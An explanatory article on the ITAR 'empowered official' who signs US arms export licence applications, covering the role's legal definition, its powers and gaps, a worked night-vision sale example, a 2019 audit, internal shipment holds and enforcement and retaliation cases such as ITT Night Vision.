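# Empowered officials and personal accountability in export-control compliance

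## US arms export licensing and the people who sign for it

An empowered official is an employee whom a US arms exporter has authorised in writing to sign its export licence applications. The role is defined in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on exporting weapons, military services and military know-how. Although employed by the exporter, the official has the authority to investigate any part of a proposed deal and to refuse to sign. The Commerce Department regulates exports of advanced AI chips under separate rules, so anyone who wants to adapt the role for chips first has to understand how the two systems divide the work.

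### Two lists, two departments

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are based on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Section 38 of the act lets the president control trade in defence articles, meaning military goods and the technical information about them, and in defence services, such as helping a foreign army to operate or repair those goods. Presidents have delegated control of exports to the Secretary of State. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) does the daily work. It appears in older texts as the Office of Munitions Control or the Office of Defense Trade Controls.

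These goods and services make up the US Munitions List, whose 21 categories range from firearms and ammunition to spacecraft and submarines. The State Department decides what goes on the list, with the agreement of the Defense Department. State published its criteria in the Federal Register (1993). An item could be listed if it had been specifically designed or modified for a military application and had neither a predominant civil use nor a civil equivalent in performance. A specially designed item could also qualify because of its military or intelligence significance. The buyer's intended use made no difference, so a missile part bound for a museum could still qualify. A company unsure whether its product was covered could ask State for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination.

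Most other sensitive goods fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The EAR mainly cover dual-use goods, which are commercial products that also have military value. AI chips fall into this category because data-centre processors are commercial products. The Munitions List in the *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1992) did cover computers designed specifically for military use or modified to work with a listed weapon, but a general-purpose processor would have fit neither description.

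Under the EAR, the need for a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use, so the customer's plans matter far more to whether Commerce requires a licence than to whether an item counts as a munition. The boundary between the two lists also changes. During a large reform in 2013, the State Department explained in the Federal Register that it and Commerce were revising their lists together so that an item removed from one would be added to the other without a gap.

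### What counts as an export

Sending a defence article out of the country is an export. The 1993 definition also covered handing one to a foreign embassy in Washington, transferring ownership of a listed aircraft or satellite to a foreign person, and performing a defence service for a foreign person anywhere in the world.

Companies often make mistakes with technical data, which is roughly the information needed to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article, including blueprints, drawings, photographs, instructions and closely related software. Classified information about defence articles also counts. General science of the kind taught in universities, published material and basic marketing descriptions do not.

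Disclosing technical data to a foreign person is an export even if the data and the person both stay in the United States. Export lawyers call this a deemed export. Foreign persons include foreign companies and governments, as well as anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups such as refugees. If an Ohio manufacturer hires a French engineer on a work visa and gives her the drawings for a missile guidance unit, it has made an export to France.

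The current rules call such a disclosure a "release". The term covers letting a foreign person inspect an article closely enough to learn technical data from it, and passing the data on in speech or writing. In 1992, before the rules used this term, a company already needed a licence for oral, visual or documentary disclosure to foreign visitors by any medium, and the rules specifically mentioned telephone and telex.

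American controls still apply after the goods are delivered, and both re-export and retransfer need permission. The 1993 rule defined the two terms together, as a transfer to a use, user or destination that the State Department had not authorised. The department has since defined them separately, and it adjusted the definition of retransfer again in the Federal Register (2016). Broadly, a re-export now moves an item from one foreign country to another, while a retransfer changes its user or its use within a single country.

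### One sale, from registration to the records

Say that the same Ohio company has an order from the Norwegian army for two hundred guidance units.

A company must generally register with DDTC before it can get an export licence, though registration itself gives no right to export. Manufacturers of defence articles must register even if they never export, because registration exists mainly so that the government knows who is in the business. In 1992, a senior officer empowered by the company for the purpose had to sign the registration statement. Registration expires, and a rule change in the Federal Register (2005) required companies to submit renewals at least 30 days before the expiry date.

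Next, the company's export staff prepare the application. For unclassified hardware that will stay abroad, they use a form called the DSP-5 and attach the purchase order or similar evidence of a real sale. Before applying, they must find out who will use the units and for what. The wording in the 1992 text was "End-use must be confirmed and should not be assumed." If the units count as significant military equipment, a class of items under tighter control, the Norwegian side must sign a certificate promising not to pass them on without American approval.

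As of 2004, the Code of Federal Regulations required a license application to include a letter signed by a "responsible official empowered by the applicant." The letter had to contain statements about the company and its senior officers, from the chief executive down. These people matter because the State Department generally will not license anyone convicted under listed export, espionage and related laws, anyone under indictment for such a crime, or anyone it has barred from the trade. The empowered official then signs the application itself, and can stop the deal at this point by declining to sign.

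At DDTC, licensing officers review the file and can demand any document relevant to the transaction. They commonly consult the Defense Department, whose staff judge what the technology would give a foreign military. For the largest sales, the executive branch must notify Congress before approving the licence. The State Department can then grant the licence, grant it with conditions, return the application or refuse it.

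A licence permits the export of specific articles only. Since 1993, licences have been valid for four years instead of three, but a licence expires early if the company ships the full value that State authorised.

When the units are ready, the company or its freight forwarder files the export details with customs, and customs officers can stop the cargo and compare it with the licence. Technical data is harder to police because an engineer can email drawings or describe them in conversation. The 1993 rule created a separate procedure for unclassified data. It also allowed exporters to endorse their own licences in some situations, so the exporter, rather than a customs officer, records what has gone out.

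The company must then keep its records, for five years under the 1993 rule, and show them to State Department and customs officials on request. Since 2005, electronic systems that store these records have had to log every change, including who made it and when.

### Why the government takes the exporter's word

Almost every fact in the Norwegian file comes from the company. Its engineers know what the guidance unit can do, its sales staff have met the buyer, and its shipping clerks know which forwarder will carry the crates and through which port. A licensing officer in Washington sees a description of all this and can ask for more documents, but the company will write most of those as well.

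The government depends on exporters even before they file a license application. Ordinarily, the company itself decides whether its product is on the Munitions List and whether one of the many exemptions from licensing applies. A company that wrongly concludes, honestly or otherwise, that it needs no license never applies for one. The government also relies heavily on the exporter once an agreement is approved. In 1992, a company sending technical data abroad under an agreement with a foreign partner had to certify for itself that the data stayed within the agreement's limits.

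The Commerce Department also relies on applicants to disclose what they know. The application rules in the Export Administration Regulations, as they stood in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), required applicants to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if they knew that enforcement or customs agents had detained or seized the goods. The rules also barred applications for goods already aboard the carrier. BIS might catch a lie about loading from shipping records, but the duty to report a seizure depends on what the applicant knows.

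In 2009 the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls Compliance described its work as including company visits, watch-list screening and an end-use monitoring programme called Blue Lantern, in which US officials look into where exported arms are going or have gone. The office had about 7,500 manufacturers, exporters and brokers on its register. Visits and spot checks across that many registrants can deter false statements and expose some of them, but they cannot replace the statements. Establishing the same facts independently would take a very large inspectorate, and its inspectors would still be unable to check what was said in conversations.

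Requiring a named person to sign is one way to improve the statements in license applications. A company can file a false application without anyone lying. For example, a salesman may know that the buyer has a sister firm in another country, and an engineer may know that the unit has a second use, but neither of them sees the form. If one person must sign, and has the right to ask questions first, it is that person's job to put these facts together. Investigators also know whom to question afterwards. The signatory has a personal stake in the application too, because individuals as well as companies can be penalized for export violations.

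This arrangement has two obvious weaknesses. The signatory draws a salary from the applicant and learns about the deal from colleagues who may want it to go through. The signature requirement also covers only exports for which a company applies for a licence. If a company wrongly decides that its product is not on the list, the empowered official may never hear of the sale, unless the company has chosen to have that official review such decisions.

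### Where the role came from

The ITAR required a signature on applications before it used the title "empowered official." By the 1992 edition, every application had to be signed by a "responsible official," a US person whom the registrant had empowered to sign. The last amendment listed for that section is from October 1989, so the requirement is at least that old. The requirement for a covering letter was added between 1984 and 1993. The section containing it was not yet in the ITAR when State reissued the regulations in the Federal Register (1984), but it was there by the 1993 rule.

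None of this gave companies much guidance on whom to choose to sign. Under the 1992 wording of the signature rule, a junior clerk with a letter of authority might have qualified, depending on how strictly one read the word "responsible".

The State Department published a proposed revision of the ITAR in May 1992 and the final version on 22 July 1993, effective the same day. The final version added § 120.25, "Empowered official", which required a manager on the company's own payroll who knows the law and the penalties, can examine any aspect of a transaction, and can refuse to sign without reprisal. The Code of Federal Regulations (1999) traces the part of the ITAR containing that section to the July 1993 rule, and the role in its present form dates from then.

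Why State created the empowered official role is less clear. In the preamble to the 1993 rule, the department went through the regulations section by section and said it would note the substantive changes, but it did not mention § 120.25. It described the rule as a whole as a clarification that would reduce the burden on exporters. It named the longer life of licences and a new policy for deciding what belongs on the Munitions List as the most significant changes. It mentioned no scandal or prosecution that had shown a need for a stronger signatory.

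The text of the rule suggests that the State Department wanted the signature to mean that somebody had checked the application. The rule requires the registrant to empower the signatory, which is enough to prove that the person can bind the company. It also requires that the signatory know the law, have a right to inquire and be protected when refusing to sign, none of which is needed to prove that authority.

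The 1993 rule that defined the empowered official, a person inside each exporter with the power to refuse to sign, also relied more on exporters in other ways. It exempted several classes of export from licensing, including spare parts worth $500 or less, parts going abroad for assembly within the same company, and items returning to trade shows under an earlier approval. It also widened self-endorsement and encouraged companies to report their own possible violations. The new role may have been a condition of this greater reliance, but the preamble does not connect the two, and the definition may simply have formalized what careful companies were already doing.

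The ITAR's definition of an empowered official has changed little since 1993. It was still § 120.25 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Empowered Official* (2021). State then gathered the ITAR's general definitions into one place, as the Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) explains, and the definition became § 120.67. The current text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Empowered official* (2022), differs in substance from the 1993 original on two points, both about brokers, who arrange arms deals between others. The official's right to inquire now extends to brokering, and a foreign broker may appoint a foreign person to the post.

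## What an empowered official must be, may do and signs

The definition in 22 CFR § 120.67 joins four conditions with "and", so a person must meet all four to hold the role, whatever title the company has given them. Three concern the person and the job, and the fourth is a set of powers that the employer must grant.

### Who can hold the post

The official must be a US person, unless the official works for a foreign broker. An individual is a US person if the ITAR do not treat them as a foreign person. Some foreign brokers must register with the State Department, including foreign companies that Americans own or control.

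The official must also work directly for the applicant or one of its subsidiaries. That excludes outside lawyers and consultants, even if they prepare all of a small company's export paperwork. It probably excludes contract staff too. The ITAR have a broader term, "regular employee", which includes some long-term contractors who work full time at the company's site and under its direction. But the definition of an empowered official requires someone "directly employed", the same words that the regulations use for ordinary permanent staff.

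An empowered official's job must carry "authority for policy or management within the applicant organization". A compliance manager who writes the company's export policy but runs no business unit would seem to qualify, and so would a factory director. The definition sets no minimum rank or reporting line. It also has no rule on conflicts of interest, so a vice-president for sales whose bonus depends on a deal could decide whether to sign for it.

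The company must empower the official in writing to sign applications, but it can choose the wording. The *Empowered Official (EO) Appointment Letter Template* (2014) from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, is a letter on company letterhead from the general manager or president. It has room for several appointees, with the most senior first, and the ITAR definition does not limit the number of officials. The letter also includes an instruction to keep up with export and import law.

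Finally, the official must understand "the various export control statutes and regulations" and the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for breaking the arms rules. The plural suggests that knowing the ITAR alone is not enough, which makes sense because a State Department licence can also cover Commerce-controlled goods that go with a defence article. But the definition does not require an examination, minimum training or DDTC approval of the appointee, so in practice the company decides whether its official knows enough. The condition may matter most after something has gone wrong, because an official who took the job on these terms will struggle to plead ignorance of the law.

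If a company appoints its export manager in writing but tells her never to question the sales department, she is not an empowered official under the wording of the definition, because she lacks independent authority. Her applications would lack a certification that the rules require, and State can refuse or revoke a licence when the applicant omits required documents. But State would be unlikely to notice, because nothing on the form would reveal the instruction.

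### Three powers, and none to stop a shipment

The official's first power is to inquire into "any aspect" of a proposed export, temporary import or brokering activity. That wording is broad enough to cover the price, the agent's commission and the buyer's other customers. The power applies whether or not the transaction needs a licence, so if colleagues plan to ship something under an exemption, the official may still ask about the sale even though there is no application to sign.

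The second power is to verify that the transaction is legal and that the information in the application is accurate. Here too, the definition gives the official an authority but no duty to use it, so an official who signs every application without asking questions does not breach § 120.67 itself. *22 CFR Part 123* requires the exporter to find out who will receive the goods and for what use. A company will usually rely on its official to help meet that duty.

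The third is the power to refuse to sign "without prejudice or other adverse recourse". This means the company should not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish the official for refusing. Retaliation would be good evidence that the official never had the independence the role requires, but § 120.67 provides no complaint procedure or remedy for the official and sets no specific penalty for an employer who retaliates.

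A refusal does not necessarily end the deal. If the company has a second empowered official, it can ask that person to sign instead. The definition does not forbid this or require anyone to tell the second official that the first one refused.

None of the three powers allows the official to stop a shipment. The power to refuse applies to "any license application or other request for approval", so once State has issued the licence, the official may have nothing left to refuse for up to four years. Goods that have not left the country are arguably still a "proposed export", so the official can keep asking questions until they are on the aircraft, but the warehouse can release them without the official's signature.

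The same gap exists for exports that need no licence. A company that uses an exemption must record "the natural person responsible for the transaction", but that person need not be an empowered official and might be a shipping manager.

The express powers to stop goods belong to the government. Under *22 CFR Part 127*, customs officers can inspect, detain and seize illegal exports. State can suspend or revoke a licence without prior notice. A company's internal rules can give its empowered official the power to hold shipments, but § 120.67 does not require this.

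### The documents and what each signature asserts

An empowered official must provide a certification with every licence application, whether the form is the DSP-5 that the Norwegian order needed, the DSP-73 for temporary exports, the DSP-61 for temporary imports or the DSP-85 for anything classified. The official also signs other requests for State's approval and may certify a company's report of its own violations.

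| Document | Who signs | What the signature asserts | Standard of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Empowered official | The goods, value, use and parties are as described | No "best of my knowledge" qualifier in the application rule |
| Eligibility letter | Empowered official | Whether the company, its leaders or the other parties have relevant charges, convictions or bans | Unqualified for the company and its leaders; best of the applicant's knowledge for other parties |
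| Request to approve a manufacturing or technical assistance agreement | Empowered official | The agreement with the foreign partner is as described | An eligibility letter, with its two standards, goes with the request |
| Request to approve a re-export or retransfer | Empowered official, if the US company is applying | The new user, use and destination are as described | As for a licence application |
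| Non-transfer certificate (DSP-83) | The applicant, the foreign consignee and the foreign end-user | The foreign parties will not pass the goods on without permission | A promise about future conduct |
| Voluntary disclosure | Empowered official or senior officer | The account of the violation is true and correct | Best of the signatory's knowledge and belief |

Section 126.13 requires the eligibility letter, which is the covering letter in the Norwegian example. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) still called its signatory by the older title "responsible official", but Part 123 now treats the letter as the empowered official's certification. The letter covers the top executives, the general counsel and every board member, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Required information*. The relevant crimes include foreign bribery, sabotage and sanctions offences as well as arms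 smuggling. So the official may have to ask the board whether any member is under indictment.

The letter applies a looser standard to outsiders such as the freight forwarder and the foreign buyer, but that standard is the best of the *applicant's* knowledge, and the applicant is the company. If the sales director has heard that the buyer's owner has a conviction, the company arguably knows it even if the official does not. An official who wants the letter to be true therefore has to ask colleagues what they know.

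Under the ITAR, an exporter is expected to review "all readily available information" about the facts in an application, including public information and what the other parties to the deal can readily supply, but is not expected to be certain of those facts. It is unlawful to use an application or supporting paper, such as an invoice or purchase order, that contains a false statement or leaves out a material fact.

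Agreements need more explanation than shipments. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Required information in letters of transmittal* (2023), a company that wants a foreign partner to build its product under licence must send an explanatory letter as well as the eligibility letter.

Whoever signs a voluntary disclosure certifies that the account is true to the best of "that person's" knowledge and belief. The certification covers the whole submission, including the parts that call for judgement. The State Department's *Instructions for Form DS 7787*, the disclosure form, state that some fields, such as the type of violation, require a subjective assessment, and that filers can explain their answers in the space provided.

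An empowered official can refuse to sign an application on their own authority, but needs senior management's agreement to make a voluntary disclosure. DDTC does not count a disclosure as voluntary, so the company can earn no credit for it, unless senior management knew about it and authorised it. DDTC can also require a senior officer's signature if there is a major violation or a systemic pattern of violations, or if the company has no effective compliance programme. The State Department's *Voluntary Disclosures* (2007) gave DDTC that option, presumably to stop top managers from leaving the most serious disclosures to compliance staff.

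A disclosure should also identify everyone known or suspected to be involved. The official who signed a faulty application may therefore end up certifying an account of their own mistake, and the certification rule does not disqualify them.

### An example: night-vision tubes for a Danish buyer

A company in New Hampshire makes image intensifier tubes, the part of a night-vision goggle that amplifies faint light. A Danish manufacturer orders 400 of them for $1.2 million to build goggles for the Danish army. Denmark belongs to NATO, and the sale is too small to require notice to Congress, since the lowest threshold for selling this kind of equipment to a NATO country is $25 million.

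The empowered official first needs to know whether State or Commerce controls the tube, since each department's list includes some night-vision parts. She will need an engineer to compare the tube's performance with the list entries. If the tube falls in a Munitions List paragraph marked with an asterisk, it is significant military equipment, and her company, the goggle-maker and the army must all sign the non-transfer certificate.

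The price brings in another document. Because the tubes are for a foreign army and cost more than $500,000, the company must add a statement about political contributions, fees and commissions, under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *22 CFR Part 130*. She asks the sales staff whether an agent is taking a cut. (A proposed rule of June 2026, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)*, would simplify this reporting.)

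The empowered official might have nothing to sign if the buyer were British or Australian, because *22 CFR Part 126* now includes exemptions for defence trade among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Next she checks the names of her own company's officers and directors, the goggle-maker, the freight forwarder and the army unit that will receive the goggles. Then she compares the quantities. The army's contract is for 180 goggles with two tubes each, or 360 tubes, but the order is for 400. The sales manager says the other 40 are spares. That is plausible, but she has the right to ask, so she checks with the goggle-maker, which confirms by email that the army wants spares. She makes sure that the application, the purchase order and the non-transfer certificate all show the same number, and then she signs.

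She still lacks a good deal of information. The goggle-maker may have another customer in mind for the spares. One of its directors may be under an unannounced investigation. If the sales manager took a call about a buyer in a third country and didn't report it, the file will not show it. The non-transfer certificate is only a promise. US embassy staff may visit the buyer before State decides on the licence, but State does not order this check for every application.

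Suppose the email was false, and the goggle-maker always meant to sell the 40 spare tubes to a private security firm in Copenhagen. If the empowered official finds out before the company applies, she can refuse to sign until the application names the firm.

If she finds out after State has issued the licence, the company needs a new licence for the 40 tubes, because the existing one covers only the use and the parties described in the application, and State will not amend it to add an end-user. (State can amend a licence to fix an obvious typing error or add an American freight forwarder.) She can refuse to sign the new application and warn her colleagues, but § 120.67 gives her no authority over the warehouse. If the warehouse sends all 400 tubes under the old licence, the company will have exported 40 of them without approval for their real use.

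She might also learn the truth only after the goggle-maker has received the tubes and sold the spares on. That sale is a retransfer, which needed State's permission. The exemption for American components built into foreign military products does not apply here, for two reasons. It covers only sales to NATO and certain allied governments, and it excludes significant military equipment. The American company may also have to answer for the sale, because a licence holder is responsible for how those entrusted with the goods handle them abroad.

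The company would then have to decide whether to disclose. If it does, it should notify DDTC immediately and send a full account within 60 days, though an empowered official or senior officer can ask in writing for more time. If the tubes have gone to an embargoed country, the company must inform DDTC.

If the email had been honest and the goggle-maker had changed its plans later, the result for the company would be much the same, because the licence still would not cover the security firm. The difference matters more for the official, because her application would have been true when she signed it. Her personal liability depends largely on what she knew and what she did about it.

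### What the 2019 audit found in approved applications

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of State Directorate of Defense Trade Controls Export Licensing* (2019) tested whether licensing officers noticed incomplete applications, as they are supposed to. The auditors examined 21 applications for permanent exports that officers had approved. Twenty lacked information that DDTC's procedures required, and officers should have returned five to the applicant.

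Thirteen applications had purchase orders without required details, such as the end use. In eight, the quantities, articles or values on the non-transfer certificate did not match the rest of the file. Seven gave a post office box or a vague address, and two did not state a specific purpose for the export.

DDTC's managers replied that some of these were no longer defects. They said DDTC now let companies give the end use in another document, for example, but had not updated its written procedures. That is a fair answer for many of the purchase orders, but not for the eight mismatched certificates. The managers agreed that an officer should have sought an explanation for those and noted it in the file, and the auditors found no such notes.

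The audit tested the government's reviewers and did not examine how the companies' signatories had prepared the applications, so it cannot show whether the signatories were careless. Its 21 cases are also too few to give a reliable error rate for all applications, and at least one was included because it had already gone badly wrong. Even so, an empowered official who compared the certificate with the purchase order before signing would have had a good chance of catching the mismatches.

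The case that went wrong began in July 2017, when an American gun manufacturer applied to sell 400,000 rifles and 586 million rounds of ammunition to the Philippines Bureau of Customs. Officers had returned the company's first two applications because of errors. An officer reviewed the third and found it in order the next day. The State Department's regional and arms-transfer offices agreed, and he issued the licence in August.

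The sale was worth more than $1 billion, but his authority was limited to $50 million. He also failed to prepare the required notice to Congress. He said this was because his screen had dropped a zero from the price, but nobody could reproduce the fault.

In October the US embassy in Manila reported that someone, apparently the manufacturer, could not reach the deal's intermediary. DDTC then learned that the intermediary and a Florida company in the transaction had "disappeared", and that the Philippine customs bureau had dismissed an officer involved in it. DDTC revoked the licence in November. The auditors found that the purchase order did not state an end use and that the line for the Philippine government's signature was blank. A signatory at the manufacturer could have seen both problems before applying, though the intermediary's disappearance would have been much harder to foresee.

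The State Department Office of Inspector General blamed outdated procedures and poor training. DDTC's licensing office had lost 28 per cent of its staff by July 2018 and had moved its trainers to reviewing applications. The auditors made 11 recommendations, including new written procedures, annual training and a second signature on licences in every division. The responsible bureau agreed to the changes and said it had already introduced a second review. When the audit came out, the bureau had not yet shown that it had carried out any of the 11 recommendations.

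## Holding a shipment inside a company

The empowered official at the New Hampshire night-vision company could refuse to sign a licence application, but she had no power to stop the warehouse from shipping the tubes. Only her employer could give her that power, which companies usually do through a shipment hold, an instruction to keep goods where they are until someone has answered a question about them. How well a hold works depends largely on who can lift it and whom that person works for.

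### From an order to a release

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Compliance Guidelines* are for companies that export dual-use goods, but an arms exporter can use the same approach. BIS recommends letting all staff place a hold on a questionable transaction and stating in writing who has the authority to release the goods or cancel the export. A shipping clerk who notices an odd delivery address can then stop the shipment without having to prove anything, and whoever wants the goods to leave has to satisfy the person with release authority.

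BIS suggests that the order system automatically block an order if one of the parties matches a name on a government list, or if nobody has yet decided whether the export needs a licence. It also advises companies to screen the parties when the order arrives and again before the goods leave, since a buyer can be added to a list in between. For shipments through places known for diversion, compliance managers should have a separate hold-and-release process.

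If the New Hampshire company builds this into its software, the system blocks the Danish order for 400 tubes until an engineer has recorded which control list covers the tube and the official has entered the licence number. If the official later learns that 40 of the tubes are for a security firm in Copenhagen, she marks the order as held, which stops the warehouse from printing a shipping label. She would probably hold all 400, because the licence application contained a false statement about some of them.

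The sales manager will object, so the procedure needs a route for objections. He might appeal to the general counsel, but he should not be able to lift the hold himself or choose who hears the appeal. The hold should also stay in place if nobody answers, because a hold that expired after two days would release the tubes if the lawyer was too busy to respond.

BIS advises exporters to record every screening, and to keep notes of who classified a product and how they reached the decision, even where the regulations do not require it. A company should likewise record who placed a hold and why, what evidence came in, and who released the goods and on what grounds. Keeping the customer's email is much better than writing "Customer confirmed", because an auditor cannot tell from that entry what the customer confirmed or to whom.

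A block in the order system stops only exports that go through that system, so an engineer can still email a drawing. *Ex-Employee Accuses Security Company of ITAR Violations* (Burns, 2010) describes a lawsuit in which a former employee of a Tennessee security firm alleged that the firm had asked staff to carry night-vision equipment in their checked baggage to avoid needing a licence. The firm denied the allegations. For technical data, BIS recommends a technology control plan, which combines physical and computer security with checks on who has access.

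Holds are also weaker once the goods reach a freight forwarder, particularly one that the foreign buyer chose. The exporter then has to contact the forwarder before the aircraft leaves. BIS warns exporters that they remain principally responsible for compliance even if they leave the paperwork to someone else.

### What the two departments advise

The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) has published two versions of its compliance advice. The older one, *Compliance Program Guidelines*, is a four-page checklist that does not mention shipment holds. It covers the duties and authority of "key persons", including empowered officials, and suggests periodic audits, customer screening, and tying some promotions to an understanding of compliance.

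In May 2022 a DDTC compliance official told universities that replacement guidelines were coming and would draw on recommendations from an industry advisory group. According to the slides for the talk, *U.S. Universities and the ITAR* (Trettin, 2022), the best programmes "don't need to be complicated – they need to work". DDTC published the new guidelines that December. The 63-page document closely mirrors the guidelines BIS published in January 2017 (Clifford Chance, *ITAR Compliance Programs*, 2022).

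| | DDTC, earlier version | DDTC, December 2022 | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | A directive from senior managers to comply, with adequate resources | A statement signed by a senior executive and sent to all staff at least once a year | A similar annual statement, including a promise to make no sale that breaks the rules |
| Key persons' authority | Identify senior executives and empowered officials, with their duties and authority | Identify who oversees the programme, investigates violations, corrects them and submits documents to DDTC | Give compliance staff enough authority, and identify who can release or stop an export |
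| Stopping goods | No mention of holds | Have procedures to stop suspected violations | Let any employee place a hold, and block unresolved orders automatically |
| Audits | Periodic | Regular, independent and objective | At least annual, with outside auditors from time to time if the company can afford them |
| Retaliation | No mention, though staff can report to an ombudsman | Assure staff that they can report without retaliation | Assure staff that they can report in good faith without retaliation |
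| Legal force | Advice | Advice, though following it can reduce a penalty | Advice, though following it can reduce a penalty |

WorldECR's *DDTC publishes new ICP guidelines* (2022) quotes the December 2022 guidelines' list of seven areas of authority that a company should assign. They include answering export questions, finding the root causes of violations and submitting documents to DDTC, but not holding or releasing a shipment. A company could therefore assign all seven and still have nobody who can tell the warehouse to stop a shipment. The guidelines do call for empowered officials on the compliance staff, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*, but the ITAR's definition of the role gives such an official no authority over the warehouse.

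None of these documents binds exporters. DDTC's website introduced the short version with the words "strongly advises". Diamond, Varma and Guerrero of the law firm Thompson Hine note that the 2022 guidelines are only a guide, and that the statute and the ITAR prevail if there is any discrepancy. BIS does not dispute the objection that the EAR do not require a compliance programme. It suggests that compliance managers who hear this from a boss reply by explaining the benefits.

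Still, companies have a financial reason to follow the advice. DDTC will treat a programme tailored to the company's risks as a mitigating factor in an enforcement action, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. defense article and services trade regulator outlines expectations for global compliance*. BIS promises "great weight" in mitigation for a programme that contains all its recommended elements. Clifford Chance expects companies that neglect DDTC's elements to face more scrutiny and perhaps larger penalties. But this matters only after a violation, and a company with no hold procedure breaks no rule if its goods happen to leave lawfully.

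### How a hold fails

ITT Night Vision, a Virginia company that made night-vision equipment for the US military, had employees who knew the export rules and spoke up about them. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* on its criminal investigation of the company describes what happened to some of these employees.

In November 1998 a manager asked an employee to send sensitive equipment to a foreign customer. She told him that the company had no licence for it and offered to apply for one. He said the State Department would never approve it. She agreed that it wouldn't, and he ordered her to ship the equipment anyway. She did, but wrote on the shipping papers that she was acting over her own objections.

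The right to refuse to sign a license application was useless here because the manager did not intend to apply for one. The investigators do not say whether she was an empowered official, but it would have made little difference. She recorded the override in a note and told staff at ITT Defense, the group that oversaw the night-vision business. Its managers responded by putting the man who had given the order in charge of ITAR compliance at ITT Night Vision. Nobody told the government, which learned of the shipment only through its own investigation. Recording an override helps only if the record reaches someone willing to act on it.

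ITT's reporting lines were no better. In May 2000 the company hired an export licence manager, who had insisted on reporting directly to the general manager. After he began to report serious problems in writing, the company told him that he would no longer report to the general manager, and he resigned after seven weeks in the job. BIS warns against putting sales in charge of compliance, and against making compliance staff so junior that they cannot reach senior managers. ITT's manager had a suitable reporting line at first, but the general manager's office was evidently able to remove it. A company could protect such a line by requiring the board's consent to change it.

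The shipping department is also a poor place for the official, because its job is to ship goods quickly. Glynn (2019), in *Is Your ITAR Empowered Official Qualified?*, makes this point while discussing R.E. Darling, a maker of rubber and composite products. DDTC alleged that Darling's empowered official had no authority over policy or management and did not understand the export rules. The official had nonetheless prepared, signed and submitted licence applications. DDTC charged the parent company with six violations, including one for the appointment. The company settled for $400,000 and had to accept an external audit. State can therefore punish a company for choosing the wrong signatory, although it did so here only after other things had gone wrong.

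Even a well-qualified signatory can certify something false if other people control the facts. In 2000 ITT disclosed to the State Department that it had lost track of night-vision equipment lent to foreign customers. Its lawyers wrote in the first letter that the company had "recently discovered" the violations, although at least 27 managers and employees had received a list of the overdue equipment two years earlier. ITT Defense's top export compliance manager argued that the phrase was false and misleading, and the lawyers dropped it from the second letter but never corrected the first.

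A chart attached to the second letter listed one set of goggles as unrecoverable. An earlier draft had explained that a foreign defence minister, when shown the goggles, had taken them as a gift. An ITT manager certified that the disclosure was true to the best of "the Company's" knowledge. Anyone who certifies a disclosure needs to see the drafts and the underlying records, and to be able to question the people who produced them, including the lawyers.

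A manager who is refused by one empowered official may try another. The company can make this harder by recording refusals in the same log as holds, and by barring the second official from signing until they have read the first one's reasons. This would not help much if both officials report to the manager who wants the signature. Someone with enough authority can also override the hold, as allegedly happened at the server maker Super Micro.

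Exemptions are harder to police because they require no application. The lawsuit that Burns describes also alleged that the Tennessee firm had avoided applying for a licence by sending ammunition abroad in several shipments, each under an exemption for up to 1,000 cartridges. Courts had already dismissed similar suits against the firm, so the allegation is weak evidence about what it did. But the method would be easy to use, because each shipment would look small and lawful to the clerk who packed it. A company could catch this by holding every order it plans to ship under an exemption until a compliance officer has checked the customer's running total.

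### Protection for an official who refuses

The ITT employee later told her manager that she would no longer break the law, even if she lost her job. If he had dismissed her, § 120.67 would probably not have helped, because its clause on reprisals protects an official who refuses to sign, and she had objected to a shipment. An official dismissed for holding a pallet or asking about a commission is in much the same position. That official could argue that the company had taken away her independent authority to inquire, but the clause does not cover inquiries.

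State could enforce the clause by charging the company, much as it charged Darling's parent over the official's qualifications. Any penalty would go to the government. Section 120.67 gives the official no remedy of her own, so she would still have lost her job.

Web searches turn up no case in which State or a court has applied the clause to an official who suffered for refusing. A case-law database might contain one, and some disputes presumably settle privately. It is also doubtful that an official could sue under the ITAR. An anonymous reader's comment on Burns's article refers to a 1995 federal decision in Washington that found no private right to sue under the arms export rules. The comment is poor authority, but nothing in § 120.67 suggests that such a right exists.

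A dismissed official would therefore have to rely on some other law, most obviously through a state-law claim for wrongful dismissal. Cowboy State Daily's *Company Accused Of Breaking Arms Sales Regulations Sued In Wyoming* (2022) reported on George Pazos, who sued Tungsten Heavy Powder and its Wyoming subsidiary. He said the company had fired him for refusing to help relabel Chinese tungsten as American. The federal government had already fined the company more than $5 million over allegations that it lied about the source of tungsten sold to Israel. Pazos's claim was still an allegation when the newspaper reported it, but an empowered official would have to make a similar argument.

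Employees of publicly traded companies who face retaliation may be able to sue under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting that protects people who report securities violations. In *Smith v. Coupang*, a former employee said the online retailer had retaliated against him for reporting dealings with Iranian entities. A federal court in Washington state let his claim proceed in March 2025. Proskauer's *Washington Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss SOX Whistleblower Claim* (2025) explains that both sides agreed the act does not protect someone who reports only a breach of the law restricting such dealings. Smith's claim survived because he also argued that Coupang had to disclose the transactions to investors and lacked adequate internal controls. An official who has complained only about an export licence would need a similar link to the company's accounts or disclosures,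 and at a private company she would probably have no claim under the act.

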